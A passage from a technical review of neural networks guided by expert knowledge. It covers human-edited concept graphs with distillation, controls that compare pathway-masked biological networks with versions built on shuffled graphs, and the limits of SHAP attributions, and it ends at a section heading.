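HNI trains a new graph network on the edited graphs, this time using the correct labels as targets instead of the classifier's outputs. The new network covers only the edited classes. HNI then trains a copy of the original classifier to reproduce the new network's probabilities, a technique called knowledge distillation.

A frozen copy of the original classifier acts as a second teacher for all the other classes. To combine the two, HNI adds up the probability that the original classifier gives to the edited classes and divides this total in the proportions that the graph network suggests. Suppose people have edited the graphs for school buses and ambulances:

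| Class | Original classifier | Graph network | Combined target |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Ambulance | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Zebra | 0.20 | – | 0.20 |

The original classifier assigns the two vehicles a total probability of 0.80, so the school bus's probability is now 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. The edits can therefore correct confusion between the two vehicles but cannot move probability from "zebra" to either of them.

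The training loss is

L = 2.5 · L_soft + L_hard,

where L_soft measures the distance from the combined target and L_hard the error on the correct labels. In most of the experiments, the copy therefore receives 100 more epochs of training on labelled photographs as well as the edited knowledge.

Distillation also trains a network to match target outputs without constraining how it reaches them. A classifier could match the target for every training photograph and still use the grass to recognise zebras. Extracting a second graph after retraining would show whether the classifier still relied on the grass, but the HNI experiments measure success by accuracy.

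### Accuracy before and after the edits

The HNI manuscript reports results on six small collections of photographs. In each, people edited the two or three classes that the classifier confused most often. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Photographs | Classes edited | Edited classes, before | Edited classes, after | All classes, before | All classes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 2 of 12 | 88.33 | 91.64 | 93.06 | 93.61 |
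| Cars | 2 of 10 | 83.33 | 91.67 | 86.33 | 88.33 |
| Monkeys | 3 of 10 | 78.75 | 85.00 | 90.00 | 93.61 |
| Flowers | 3 of 10 | 78.94 | 85.76 | 82.37 | 85.57 |
| Fashion | 3 of 6 | 61.71 | 67.14 | 73.79 | 74.37 |
| Buildings | 3 of 17 | 47.78 | 57.78 | 53.73 | 54.51 |

Accuracy on the edited classes rose every time, by 3 to 10 points, but some of these gains amount to very few photographs. The figures for cats, cars and buildings are consistent with test sets of 30 photographs per class, except for the 91.64, which contains a small error. If the test sets were that size, the retrained classifiers got two more cats, five more cars and nine more buildings right in the edited classes. They also got five fewer right among the fourteen kinds of building that nobody had edited, a loss that doesn't show in the overall accuracy.

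A larger test used GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. People with a background in machine learning edited the vehicle classes, and accuracy on vehicles rose from 68.78 to 72.28 percent. Another 22 students without that background first answered practice questions about choosing good concepts, and their edits raised vehicle accuracy to 71.13 percent. Accuracy over all 1,000 classes hardly changed in either case. The manuscript gives one accuracy for all 22 students, but not how their choices were combined or how much the result varies between training runs, so it is unclear whether the experts' 1.15-point advantage reflects their expertise.

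HNI's results for mammals are less reliable. The text reports a gain of 2 points over 13 classes, but the accompanying table repeats the cat results exactly. The reported figure of 93.06 percent for all 1,000 classes cannot be right, since the same classifier reached 69.77 percent in the vehicle test.

### Human edits or extra training?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the edits, because the edited classifier also received more training and a new teacher that had learned from the correct labels, while the original received neither. The choice of classes may also inflate the gains. If the classes were chosen because they were the most confused on the test photographs, some of their errors were due to chance, and almost any retraining would tend to reduce them.

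He and colleagues ran the control that HNI lacks. They trained a classifier on 30 kinds of military vehicle, with 70 training and 70 test photographs of each. Three aircraft carriers were hard to tell apart, so they edited those graphs, replacing two concepts, removing two edges and adding a two-way edge. They then ran the whole retraining procedure twice, once with the edited graphs and once with the originals:

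| Aircraft carrier | Original classifier | Retrained, unedited graphs | Retrained, edited graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 001 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Type 002 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Admiral Kuznetsov | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Retraining with the unedited graphs gave no improvement, so neither the additional training nor the choice of difficult classes explains the gain. This is the best evidence in this line of work that changing the graph matters, but the experiment was small. The edited graphs gave about 13 more correct answers out of 210 than the unedited ones. If the edits had corrected 25 wrong answers and made 12 correct ones wrong, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. He and colleagues also report no repeated runs.

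The edits may have helped without making the classifier's reasoning more sensible. For the Admiral Kuznetsov, the editor replaced the edge of the deck with the hull number. The number is excellent evidence when the class is a single ship, but it would fail if someone repainted the ship.

A second question is whether the changes have to be good ones. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Intervening in Black Box*, compared chosen changes with random ones, though in their system a program makes the changes and works on a list of concepts without edges. A language model writes the list, which contains phrases such as "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". A simple linear model learns to imitate the classifier from scores for how well each phrase fits the image. The program removes the concepts that most often lower the correct class or raise a wrong one, and distillation passes the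 result back to the classifier. In the control, the program removed concepts at random. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Classifier and photographs | Original | Random removal | Chosen removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50, flowers | 94.28 | 94.72 | 95.36 |
| NFResNet50, birds | 62.41 | 62.51 | 62.67 |
| NFResNet50, aircraft | 64.63 | 64.75 | 64.94 |
| ViT-Small, flowers | 97.24 | 97.81 | 98.20 |
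| ViT-Small, birds | 74.75 | 75.23 | 75.39 |
| ViT-Small, aircraft | 69.88 | 69.97 | 70.94 |

Chosen removal did best in all six cases, with an average gain of 0.72 points over the original classifier. But random removal also beat the original classifier every time, by an average of 0.30 points. One possible reason is that distillation used the validation photographs, which the original classifier had not trained on. Another is that the scores come from CLIP, a large model of images and text that may have passed on knowledge of its own. Retraining without removing anything would help to separate these effects, but Xiong and colleagues did not include that comparison.

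The aircraft-carrier experiment also did not test random edits, so it shows that a different graph helped but not that the graph had to come from someone who knew about ships. Training the same classifier several times with the original graph, with randomly edited graphs and with human-edited graphs would answer both questions.

Xiong and colleagues also checked whether retraining changed what the classifier relied on. In one photograph of a sword lily that the classifier had mistaken for a bougainvillea, the score for the spadix phrase fell from 0.11 to 0.05 after retraining, and the classifier identified the flower correctly. They picked this example from the photographs that the classifier got right only after retraining, so it does not show how often reliance on a removed concept falls.

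### New poses and new objects

Two further HNI experiments make additional training a less likely explanation, because the training photographs lacked the information that the test required. The first used three classes of toy vehicles (buses, tanks and other military vehicles). The training photographs showed each class in a single pose, which was different for each class, while the test photographs showed every class in all three poses. In the photographs that the classifier got wrong, most concepts contributed positively to the correct class, but the relationships between them contributed mostly negatively. The editors therefore kept every node and deleted every edge.

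The retrained classifier was more accurate. Further training on the same photographs would not teach it to ignore the pose, because pose and class always coincided in them. Deleting every edge is a crude correction, but it worked here because the experimenters had created a bias that lay mainly in the edges.

The other experiment tested zero-shot learning, in which a network must recognize classes it has no training examples of. The images were computer-generated and showed objects built from simple shapes such as balls and cylinders. A classifier first learned eight objects, A to H. People then described three new objects, I, J and K, as combinations of familiar parts. For object I, they specified one part each from A, E and G, arranged like the parts of D. HNI built artificial training graphs by taking those parts from existing images, and the graph network learned all eleven objects.

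For distillation, HNI used only images of classes A to H, without their correct labels. The classifier could then recognise classes I, J and K, although it had never trained on images of them. This is probably because the graph network assigns a small probability to, for example, class I whenever an image contains one of that class's parts, and the classifier learns to do the same.

The information about each new object's parts had to come from the people who described the object, so this is the clearest case of knowledge passing through a graph into a classifier. It is also a very favourable case, because the new objects consist entirely of parts that the classifier already recognises. Repeating the experiment with deliberately wrong descriptions of I, J and K would show how much of the accuracy depends on correct descriptions.

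### Preferences instead of edits

People can also correct explanations without editing a concept graph. *Explainable and Interactive Link Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (Wehner, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Bamberg, studies link prediction, in which a model proposes missing facts for a knowledge graph. The model's input is the graph itself, so there are no image features or signed contributions to compare with an expert's table.

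Wehner first built RootFinder, which learns a graph of causes and effects among sensor measurements in a car factory. When an expert marks a link as false, RootFinder records that one measurement does not affect the other and relearns the graph. In a test on 100 random sets of eight measurements, one such correction reduced the learned graph's average distance to a partly known correct graph from 0.47 to 0.44. The retrained model is a causal Bayesian network, not a neural network. Factory experts pointed out that each edit affects at most two nodes, while a production graph can have thousands, and that they did not know every measurement well enough to set firm rules.

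These problems led Wehner to LiEr, which uses people's preferences instead. A person compares two predictions with their explanations and chooses the more sensible one. For example, one prediction might place Poland in Europe because it lies in Central Europe, which is part of Europe, while the other might place it in Asia because it borders Germany, which borders Austria. LiEr makes predictions by following paths through the knowledge graph, and its neural network learns to increase a reward that includes these preferences. The feedback therefore directly trains the network that makes the predictions, without an imitation or distillation step.

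Comparing two explanations requires less knowledge than writing a rule or correcting a graph, and the software can choose pairs about which the model is uncertain. However, preferences can be inconsistent. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking satisfies all three. Wehner applied LiEr to electric-vehicle production and reports that preferences made its predicted causes of faults agree with expert knowledge. The faults in that case study had synthetic causes, so Wehner could check the predictions against a known answer, but such faults may be easier to trace than those on a real production line.

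## Comparisons between real and shuffled graphs in biology

Neither the facade experiments nor the aircraft-carrier experiment included a network with a random graph as a control. Biologists have run such controls on many neural networks. They build a graph of genes and pathways into a network's wiring, then replace the real links with random ones and retrain the network. A pathway here is a group of genes or proteins that work together in a cell, for example to copy DNA.

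### How a network copies a graph

The network has one unit for each gene and one for each pathway. It computes the values of the pathway units, h, as

h = σ((M ∘ W)x + b),

where x holds the gene measurements, W the learned weights, b a constant for each pathway, and σ a function that keeps the result within a fixed range. The mask M contains 1 where the graph links a gene to a pathway and 0 everywhere else. The symbol ∘ stands for multiplying the two tables cell by cell. A weight without a link therefore has no effect, and its gradient is zero, so training cannot restore the link.

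Suppose pathway P contains genes A and B, and pathway Q contains genes B, C and D. The mask allows five of the eight possible links. After training, M ∘ W might be:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.2 |

A tumour has mutations in A, B and D, so x = (1, 1, 0, 1). If both constants are zero, the sums are 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for P and 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 for Q. With tanh as σ, which keeps values between −1 and 1, pathway unit P has the value 0.29 and Q has the value 0.66.

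An output unit predicts whether the cancer has spread, with a weight of 2 on P and −0.5 on Q. In this patient, P contributes 2 × 0.29 = +0.58 to the score, which favours a prediction of spread, and Q contributes −0.5 × 0.66 = −0.33, which counts against it. A tumour with no mutations would score zero, so the two contributions account for the whole score of +0.25.

Further layers can link pathways to broader ones. *TRAPS* (2026) uses four layers of 1,706, 656, 306 and 163 pathways from Reactome, a public database that arranges pathways in a hierarchy. Where a branch of the hierarchy ends early, the network copies the branch's last pathway to the next layer.

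### Signs that the mask leaves open

The weight of −0.5 linking gene B to pathway P got its negative sign from training. The graph shows only that B belongs to P, which does not determine whether the weight is positive or negative.

If biologists know the direction, they can replace the mask with a table S that holds +1, −1 or 0, and compute

h = σ((S ∘ eⱽ)x + b).

Training adjusts V, and eⱽ is always positive, so each weight keeps the sign of its entry in S. For example, an entry of −1 in S with V = −0.69 gives a weight of about −0.5.

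A gene's effect on the prediction also depends on later layers, so fixing the first layer's signs does not determine it. In the example, B lowers P, which has a positive output weight, and raises Q, which has a negative one. Both routes therefore lower the score, so B counts as evidence against spread. If B raised P instead, the two routes would have opposite effects on the score, and B's overall effect could differ between patients. To guarantee the sign of B's effect, a constraint has to cover every route from B to the output.

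The sign of a pathway unit's own value is arbitrary without such a constraint. Reversing the signs of all the weights into P changes its value from 0.29 to −0.29. If the weight from P to the output also changes from 2 to −2, the contribution is still +0.58, and the network makes the same predictions for every patient. So a negative value does not mean that the pathway is inactive. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025), a review of 86 papers on these networks, mentions positive weights as one way to fix the sign.

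### Knowledge-primed networks and P-NET

*Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* traces the idea to several systems from before 2020, including DCell, which predicts yeast cell growth. Two later systems are most relevant to whether the graph's content helps.

Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, built networks from public records of how proteins and genes regulate each other. The networks were first trained to tell from a cell's gene activity whether its T cell receptor, a protein that immune cells use to detect foreign material, had been stimulated. They reached a median AUC of 0.984. AUC is the probability that a network scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary networks with the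 same number of units reached medians between 0.948 and 0.985, and the best of them had 151 times as many connections.

*Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents P-NET, a network that distinguishes primary prostate cancers from advanced, treatment-resistant ones. Its inputs are mutations and extra or missing copies of genes in 1,013 tumours, and its wiring follows 3,007 Reactome pathways. This wiring leaves about 71,000 weights, compared with more than 270 million in a fully connected network with the same units. P-NET reached an AUC of 0.93. It also ranked the gene MDM4 highly, although the gene's role in treatment resistance was unclear. Disabling MDM4 slowed the growth of prostate cancer cells in the laboratory.

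P-NET ranks genes and pathways by computing their signed contributions with DeepLIFT, adding these up over the test patients and taking the absolute value of the sum. The ranking therefore cannot show whether a pathway counts towards advanced cancer or against it. Opposite contributions also cancel, so a pathway's contributions of +0.6 in one patient and −0.6 in another add up to zero.

### Shuffled pathways in fifteen networks

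Elmarakeby and colleagues compared P-NET with fully connected networks, including one with the same number of weights. P-NET's connections are both sparse and biologically meaningful, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two properties. Comparing P-NET with a version built on a shuffled graph tests the effect of biological meaning, because shuffling removes that meaning but keeps the connections sparse.

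Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, ran this control on fifteen published networks that use pathway graphs. They had selected twenty, but code or data were unavailable for five. The tasks ranged from diagnosing Alzheimer's disease to predicting how long cancer patients survive, and the comparisons cover 29 datasets, counting each tumour type separately. The team trained both versions of each network on twenty different splits of the data into training and test sets.

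Their shuffle keeps the number of genes in each pathway but chooses the genes at random. In the four-gene example, P would still have two genes, perhaps C and D, and Q would still have three, perhaps A, B and D. For networks that take a graph as input data or turn it into an image, they randomised the links or the image's contents instead.

None of the fifteen networks did significantly better with the real graph. Three did significantly better with the shuffled one: PathDNN, MPVNN and DeepKEGG. Eight of the results were:

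| Network | Task | Measure | Real graph | Shuffled graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathDNN | Drug sensitivity | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| MPVNN | Cancer survival | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| DeepKEGG | Cancer recurrence | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 |
| P-NET | Prostate cancer state | AUC | 0.899 | 0.887–0.896 |
| BINN | Disease type from proteins | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.937–0.958 |
| PINNet | Alzheimer's disease | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 |
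| PathGNN | Long or short survival | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 |
| Pathformer | Diagnosis or prognosis | F1 | 0.609 | 0.587–0.614 |

All these measures have a maximum of 1. The C-index is the proportion of patient pairs whose order of survival the network predicts correctly. Ranges cover the results of shuffling the links between genes and pathways, the links among pathways, or both. The real and shuffled averages differ by at most 0.022 across all fifteen networks.

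For MPVNN, which Caranzano and colleagues tested on ten types of tumour, the real and shuffled graphs differed more on individual types than on average. The shuffled graph scored 0.746 on colorectal cancer, against 0.651 for the real one, but 0.598 on liver cancer, against 0.710. It scored higher than the real graph on six types, lower on three and the same on one. The choice of graph can therefore matter a good deal for a particular dataset, but the biologically correct graph is not reliably better.

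Two details of the design strengthen the result. Where the original work did not specify the training settings, Caranzano and colleagues tuned them for the real graph, which should favour it. They also repeated the test on five networks with thirty shuffles each, and found that the shuffle in their main comparison had not performed unusually well by chance.

The paper's title claims more than the evidence supports. The control shows that the particular links added little, but it doesn't show that sparsity produced the accuracy. When Caranzano and colleagues varied the proportion of missing links from 60 to 99 percent in the same five networks, the biological graphs' level of sparsity never performed better than the best alternative level, and it performed significantly worse for BINN and DeepKEGG. The evidence for sparsity itself comes more from comparisons with fully connected networks,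 such as the one for P-NET.

### Conflicting results for P-NET

An earlier test of P-NET reached the opposite conclusion, that the biological content of the pathways was important. In *Reusability report*, Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the network and trained it from thirty random starting points with the real masks and thirty with permuted ones. The permuted masks significantly lowered the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a network finds advanced cancers without raising false alarms.

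Pedersen and colleagues varied the starting weights but used the same 102 test patients throughout. Their result shows that the difference did not come from the starting weights, but not that it would hold for other patients. Caranzano and colleagues divided the patients differently in every run, which addresses that problem but adds variation to the results.

Their P-NET results are also compatible with a small benefit. All three kinds of shuffle scored below the real graph, by 0.003 to 0.012. If the runs are independent, the largest difference has a standard error of about 0.007. A true gain of 0.01 could easily fail to reach significance in twenty runs, so the lack of a significant difference does not establish that the real and shuffled graphs perform equally well.

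The shuffling method also affects how to interpret a difference between real and shuffled graphs. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), a study of networks wired like a fly's visual system, argues that preserving only the number of units and links is usually not enough. In the four-gene example, B belongs to two pathways before the shuffle but only one afterward. Heavily studied cancer genes tend to appear in many pathways, which gives them more routes to the output. A real graph could therefore outperform a shuffled graph that preserves only the total numbers of units and links, merely because the real one gives these genes more connections.

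This possibility weakens the positive result of Pedersen and colleagues, who report that their shuffle preserves only the number of weights and the sparsity. It strengthens the results of Caranzano and colleagues, whose shuffle also changes the number of pathways per gene. Their real graphs had any advantage that comes from well-connected genes, yet did not outperform the shuffled graphs.

A stricter shuffle preserves each gene's number of links. *Prioritization of causal genes from genome-wide association studies by Bayesian data integration* describes SigNet, a statistical method that uses networks of interacting genes and proteins to find the genes behind inherited traits. SigNet gave better results with the real networks than with 100 versions shuffled this way. However, SigNet is not a neural network, and it was judged by whether the genes it selected clustered in known pathways, which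 may partly reflect the same research as the interaction data. The result still suggests that biological graphs contain usable information and that the problem may lie in how masked networks use it.

Recent papers differ in the controls they use. *PPI-Net connects molecular protein interactions to functional processes in disease* (2026) removes the Reactome hierarchy, which also removes layers, so a fall in accuracy would not show that the links had to be correct. *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* compares P-NET with a randomly connected network that has the same number of connections. It also uses an intermediate control, in which the first layer groups genes into known sets and the later layers have random links. This control can separate the value of grouping related genes from the value of the hierarchy above them.

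### Smaller datasets and more relevant graphs

One argument for real graphs is that prior knowledge should help most when data are scarce. Elmarakeby and colleagues trained P-NET and a fully connected network with the same number of weights on training sets of different sizes. P-NET had a higher average AUC at every size, but the difference was significant only for sets of up to 500 tumours.

This supports the masked design over a fully connected one, but a shuffled mask might have shown the same advantage. Caranzano and colleagues found no significant advantage for the real graphs in networks that were already short of data. Fourteen of the fifteen networks they tested had fewer samples than input features, and P-NET had about 1,000 tumours for more than 27,000 features. A direct test would train real and shuffled versions on progressively smaller samples. Several of P-NET's creators co-wrote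 *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance* (Miller, Roman and colleagues, 2025), which acknowledges that the field poorly understands what kinds of data these networks need and uses simulations to investigate.

Another argument is that the databases, or the choice among them, are at fault. Caranzano and colleagues themselves point out that pathway databases omit many genes and describe relationships as fixed, although disease can change them. Selby and colleagues note that few researchers have studied how the choice of database affects the results. They also describe ParsVNN, which prunes redundant parts of a biological network. It removed up to 90 percent of the genes and improved accuracy on five datasets, so much of the original graph was apparently unnecessary.

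Fortelny and Bock provide the best evidence that a more relevant graph can help. They built a graph for T cell receptors from the shortest known routes between the receptor and the genes it influences. When they shuffled the links but kept the overall structure, the neural networks generally became less accurate. A large general database like Reactome contains many pathways that are irrelevant to a given disease, so replacing them with random links may reduce accuracy very little.

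The knowledge can also concern the prediction itself. *Knowledge-guided learning with curated prior genetic biomarkers for robust model interpretation* presents BioExPL, which guides survival models with lists of genes that researchers have already linked to each cancer. Replacing these lists with random genes lowered the C-index for liver cancer from 0.653 to 0.638 in one type of model and from 0.655 to 0.634 in another. For breast cancer, the first model's C-index fell only from 0.650 to 0.647, and for one type of lung cancer the differences were not significant.

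These gene lists resemble the historians' table more closely than a pathway database does, because they record which features matter for the outcome and not just which belong together. But if the researchers who identified the genes had used the same public tumour collections, the lists would contain information about the test patients, and part of the gain would be circular.

### How stable the explanations are

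Many biologists would accept a real graph that gave the same accuracy as a shuffled one if it made the network easier to interpret. But a label such as "cell cycle" only indicates which genes can feed into a unit. The unit may not compute anything a biologist would recognise as cell-cycle activity, even though its label looks like an explanation in biologists' own terms.

Caranzano and colleagues compared the genes that neural networks relied on when built with real and shuffled graphs. In PINNet, known Alzheimer's genes had significantly higher SHAP importance with both the real and the shuffled graph. Among DeepKEGG's 100 most important features, 21 had known links to tumours with the real graph and 20 with the shuffled one. Networks can therefore find relevant genes from the data without a correct graph. The comparison does not test pathway-level explanations, because a shuffled "pathway"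 is an arbitrary set of genes.

For two other networks, they report rank correlations between gene importances in the real and shuffled versions of 0.40 (PASNet) and 0.56 (BINN). They describe 0.40 as moderate to strong agreement, but that description is hard to judge without knowing how well gene importances would agree between two networks with the same real graph.

That agreement can be poor. If pathways P and Q contained the same genes and had the same incoming weights, the prediction would depend only on the sum of their output weights. A network with output weights of 2 for P and 0 for Q would make the same predictions as one with 0 and 2, but the attribution would go to P in the first and Q in the second, depending on the random starting weights.

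Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET with fifty new random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting weights. Accuracy hardly changed, and many units kept similar importance scores, but a considerable number did not. In each of the two highest layers, the pathway that ranked first in the published network typically ranked second in the new ones. DTox, a network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic, was much less stable. The correlations between the scores from different runs ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, so some pairs of networks ranked the units in almost opposite orders. Esser-Skala and Fortelny also reviewed 25 similar models and found only one whose creators had trained it repeatedly.

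One remedy is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so the network cannot depend on just one of several interchangeable routes. In the T cell network, Fortelny and Bock found that switching off 10 percent of units raised the median correlation between runs from 0.737 to 0.912, while the AUC fell only from 0.984 to 0.982.

Stable scores can still be misleading, because well-connected units receive more information regardless of the data. Esser-Skala and Fortelny tested this by giving every gene in P-NET the same artificial pattern, altered in all advanced cancers and normal in all primary ones. Each gene then predicted the outcome perfectly, so all genes were equally informative. Some units still scored much higher than others, and the same units did so across repeated runs.

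They also trained P-NET on the real tumours with randomly assigned labels. These networks predicted no better than chance on new patients, but their importance scores had a correlation of 0.48 with those from the correct labels. P-NET already reduces the scores of units with exceptionally many direct links, but this did not remove the bias, because the bias depends more on how many units can reach a given unit through any number of steps.

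The correction subtracts the scores obtained with random labels from the scores obtained with correct labels. After it, the androgen receptor gene, which has a well-established role in prostate cancer, still had a clearly positive score, as did MDM4. TP53, one of the best-known cancer genes, had a negative score.

TP53 may still be relevant to prostate cancer despite its negative score. The correction first gives both sets of scores the same distribution, so a gene that always ranks first with random labels cannot score higher with correct ones. In Fortelny and Bock's T cell network, a similar correction excluded the T cell receptor because it sits at the top of the graph and received the highest possible weight in both the real and the control networks. The correction identifies units whose importance exceeds what their position explains, but it can miss units that are both central and important.

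Esser-Skala and Fortelny also applied P-NET to four kinds of cancer. The correlations between the scores for different cancers ranged from 0.55 to 0.83 before the correction and from −0.02 to 0.47 after it. They take this as a sign that the scores had become more specific to each cancer. Random noise would also lower the correlations, so it would help to know whether corrected scores agree between two separate groups of patients with the same cancer.

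Shuffling the graph exposed the same problem in the T cell network. Before correction, the shuffled networks gave high weights to known regulators of the receptor about as often as the real network did. After correction, the real network was among the best, and the shuffled networks that matched it were the ones that still resembled it most. The corrected results are better evidence for the real graph than the raw rankings, though the comparison relies on regulators that biologists already knew.

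### Known biology in a plant benchmark

*GRAFT* (Serna-Aguilera, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for comparing attributions with known biology. It combines gene activity and physical traits from the same specimens of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a plant that biologists use as a model species. The experiments cover five traits, including leaf area and photosynthetic efficiency, in 23 plants from four genetic lines. For each round of training, the researchers use only the training plants to select the 1,024 most promising of more than 34,000 gene measurements.

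They compare ordinary neural networks with two kinds that use a graph. The first uses a graph that links pairs of genes whose activity rises and falls together. The second uses a hypergraph, in which a single link can join many genes, with one link for each function in the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue of what genes do.

Before training, they list the Gene Ontology functions that should matter for each trait. They then use SHAP to find each network's most important genes, test which functions are unusually common among them, and calculate the share of the expected functions that appear. With the top 200 genes, the mean shares were:

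| Trait | Ordinary network | Pairwise graph | Hypergraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf area | 0 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Flower stalk height | 0 | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| State of a photosynthetic compound (qL) | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.096 |
| Photosynthetic efficiency | 0.032 | 0 | 0.122 |
| Leaf temperature difference | 0 | 0 | 0.115 |

The hypergraph networks recovered the largest share of the expected functions for every trait, but their best result was only about an eighth, and it varied widely between test groups. Their prediction errors were close to 1 for all five traits. Since the traits have different units, Serna-Aguilera and colleagues probably rescaled each one to a standard deviation of 1. In that case, predicting the average for every plant would also give an error of about 1, so the attributions come from networks that had learned little about the traits.

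The comparison also favours the hypergraph because both its links and the test come from the Gene Ontology. Genes that share a function exchange information in these networks, which may give them similar SHAP values and make that function stand out among the top genes. The main comparisons do not include a shuffled hypergraph, which would show how much of the advantage depends on correct links.

A control of this kind changed the interpretation of another recent system, *RAG-GNN*, which combines a graph of 379 proteins with a text document about each one. The documents improved how the system grouped the proteins, but almost all of the improvement remained when each protein received a document about a different protein. The improvement had therefore come mostly from the documents' general vocabulary, not from facts about individual proteins.

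GRAFT includes a second test, which does not use the Gene Ontology, of whether a network's top genes overlap with those whose activity differs between the four plant lines. One hypergraph network, HConv, showed a very strong overlap for all five traits, with p-values between about 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻²⁸. Another, HyperGCN, used the same hypergraph but showed no more overlap than chance would produce, so the graph alone does not determine which genes a network relies on.

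Neither test covers the direction of an effect. Serna-Aguilera and colleagues average absolute SHAP values, so a network that links a growth-promoting gene to smaller leaves would score as well as one that gets the direction right.

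## What mathematics says about agreement with a graph

Suppose training has succeeded, and every contribution on every test image has the sign that the expert graph gives. Some limits on what this agreement implies about the network are mathematical and hold for any dataset and any amount of training.

### Two features that are always equal

In a hypothetical small collection of photographs, a quarter of the facades have both a broken pediment and a trefoil arch, and the rest have neither. The historians' entries for Baroque are +1 for the pediment and −1 for the arch.

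A linear classifier computes the Baroque score as

0.2 + w₁ × (broken pediment) + w₂ × (trefoil arch),

where each part counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. Any two weights that sum to 0.6 give a score of 0.8 to facades with both parts and 0.2 to facades with neither. If SHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known ones (the interventional option), each part's contribution on a facade with both is its weight times 1 − 0.25. Three possible classifiers look like this:

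| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of pediment | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weight of arch | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Contribution of pediment | +0.45 | 0 | +0.60 |
| Contribution of arch | 0 | +0.45 | −0.15 |
| Misattribution | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Score with only a pediment | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

All three make the same prediction for every photograph in the collection, but only B contradicts the historians. The two features are always equal, so the task error has the same gradient for both weights. An attribution penalty on the arch can therefore shift weight to the pediment however small λ is, leaving the classifier with no misattribution and the same predictions as before. Without a penalty, the random starting weights determine how credit is divided between the two parts, as they do for interchangeable pathways in biological networks.

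The change matters only for facades that break the pattern. On a Baroque church with a broken pediment and no trefoil arch, A gives a score of 0.8 and B gives 0.2. If the historians are right, the penalty has added knowledge that the photographs lacked. A test set from the same collection would not show this, because A and B would be equally accurate on it. So when agreement improves but accuracy stays the same, as was roughly the case for the linear versions of SHAP-Backprop on MonuMAI, the model may be better in practice or the change may make no practical difference.

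### Feature combinations that cannot occur

SHAP can distinguish A from B only by evaluating them on facades that are not in the collection. When it keeps the pediment and takes the value of the arch feature from a random facade, the result is a pediment without an arch three times out of four.

The observational option avoids this by filling in the arch according to what usually accompanies a pediment, which here is always an arch. The average score in the collection is 0.35. Learning that either part is present raises the expected score to 0.8, and learning about the other adds nothing, so each part receives half of the 0.45 increase, or +0.225, in A, B and C alike. The arch's contribution now has the wrong sign even in A, which ignores the arch, and a penalty could reduce that misattribution only by changing the predictions.

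Some unseen combinations may turn up on the next church, while others are impossible. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) presents a way to exclude the impossible ones. Its main example is a table of loan applicants that lists each person's age and life stage (young, middle or older). Age determines life stage, but to explain why a model rejected a 35-year-old, Kernel SHAP may keep the age and copy the life stage of a 63-year-old, which produces a 35-year-old in the "older" group. Life stage came out as the most important feature, with a contribution of +0.23.

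RelShap looks for such rules in the database's structure, the query that produced the table and the data, then evaluates the model only on combinations that obey them. In the loan example, the contribution of life stage fell to exactly zero and age became the most important feature. Both calculations covered every combination, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. The rules also reduce computation. If one of three features determines another, only six of the eight possible subsets are distinct, because knowing the first feature means also knowing the second.

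Lee and colleagues then ran a test with a known answer. Their predictor outputs 1 for applicants over 50 and 0 for everyone else. If age and life stage do not match, it adds an arbitrary amount, which depends on the life stage and on a setting δ that runs from 0 to 10. At the highest setting, an impossible applicant can score 9 points more than a real one of the same age. Predictions for real people depend only on age, so age should receive the larger contribution whatever the value of δ. The four methods differed in how often they evaluated impossible applicants:

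| Method | How it fills in missing features | Impossible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | From the data at large | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap | From an estimate of the region where real data lie | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | From an estimate of what accompanies the known features | 4.8% |
| RelShap | Only in ways that obey the rule | 0% |

RelShap always gave age the larger contribution. Kernel SHAP ranked life stage first more often as δ grew. The other two methods were less sensitive to δ but still ranked life stage first for a substantial share of applicants. A few percent of impossible inputs was enough to distort many explanations, though this predictor was designed to produce erratic outputs on them. Across nine other datasets, an average of between 64 and 93 percent of the combinations that standard methods evaluated broke at least one rule, depending on the method and which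 rules were counted.

RelShap is still not the right tool for comparing a network with an expert graph, because it gives the same contributions to any two networks that agree on every permitted combination. If the software inferred from the small facade collection that broken pediments and trefoil arches always go together, RelShap could no longer tell A from B. That rule would be an accident of the collection, unlike the rule about life stage, which is true by definition. Lee and colleagues let users inspect the rules first, and warn that false rules from small datasets would carry over into the explanations. For facades, it would make sense to exclude only the combinations that historians consider impossible and keep those that the photographs happen to lack.

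### What the sign of a contribution implies

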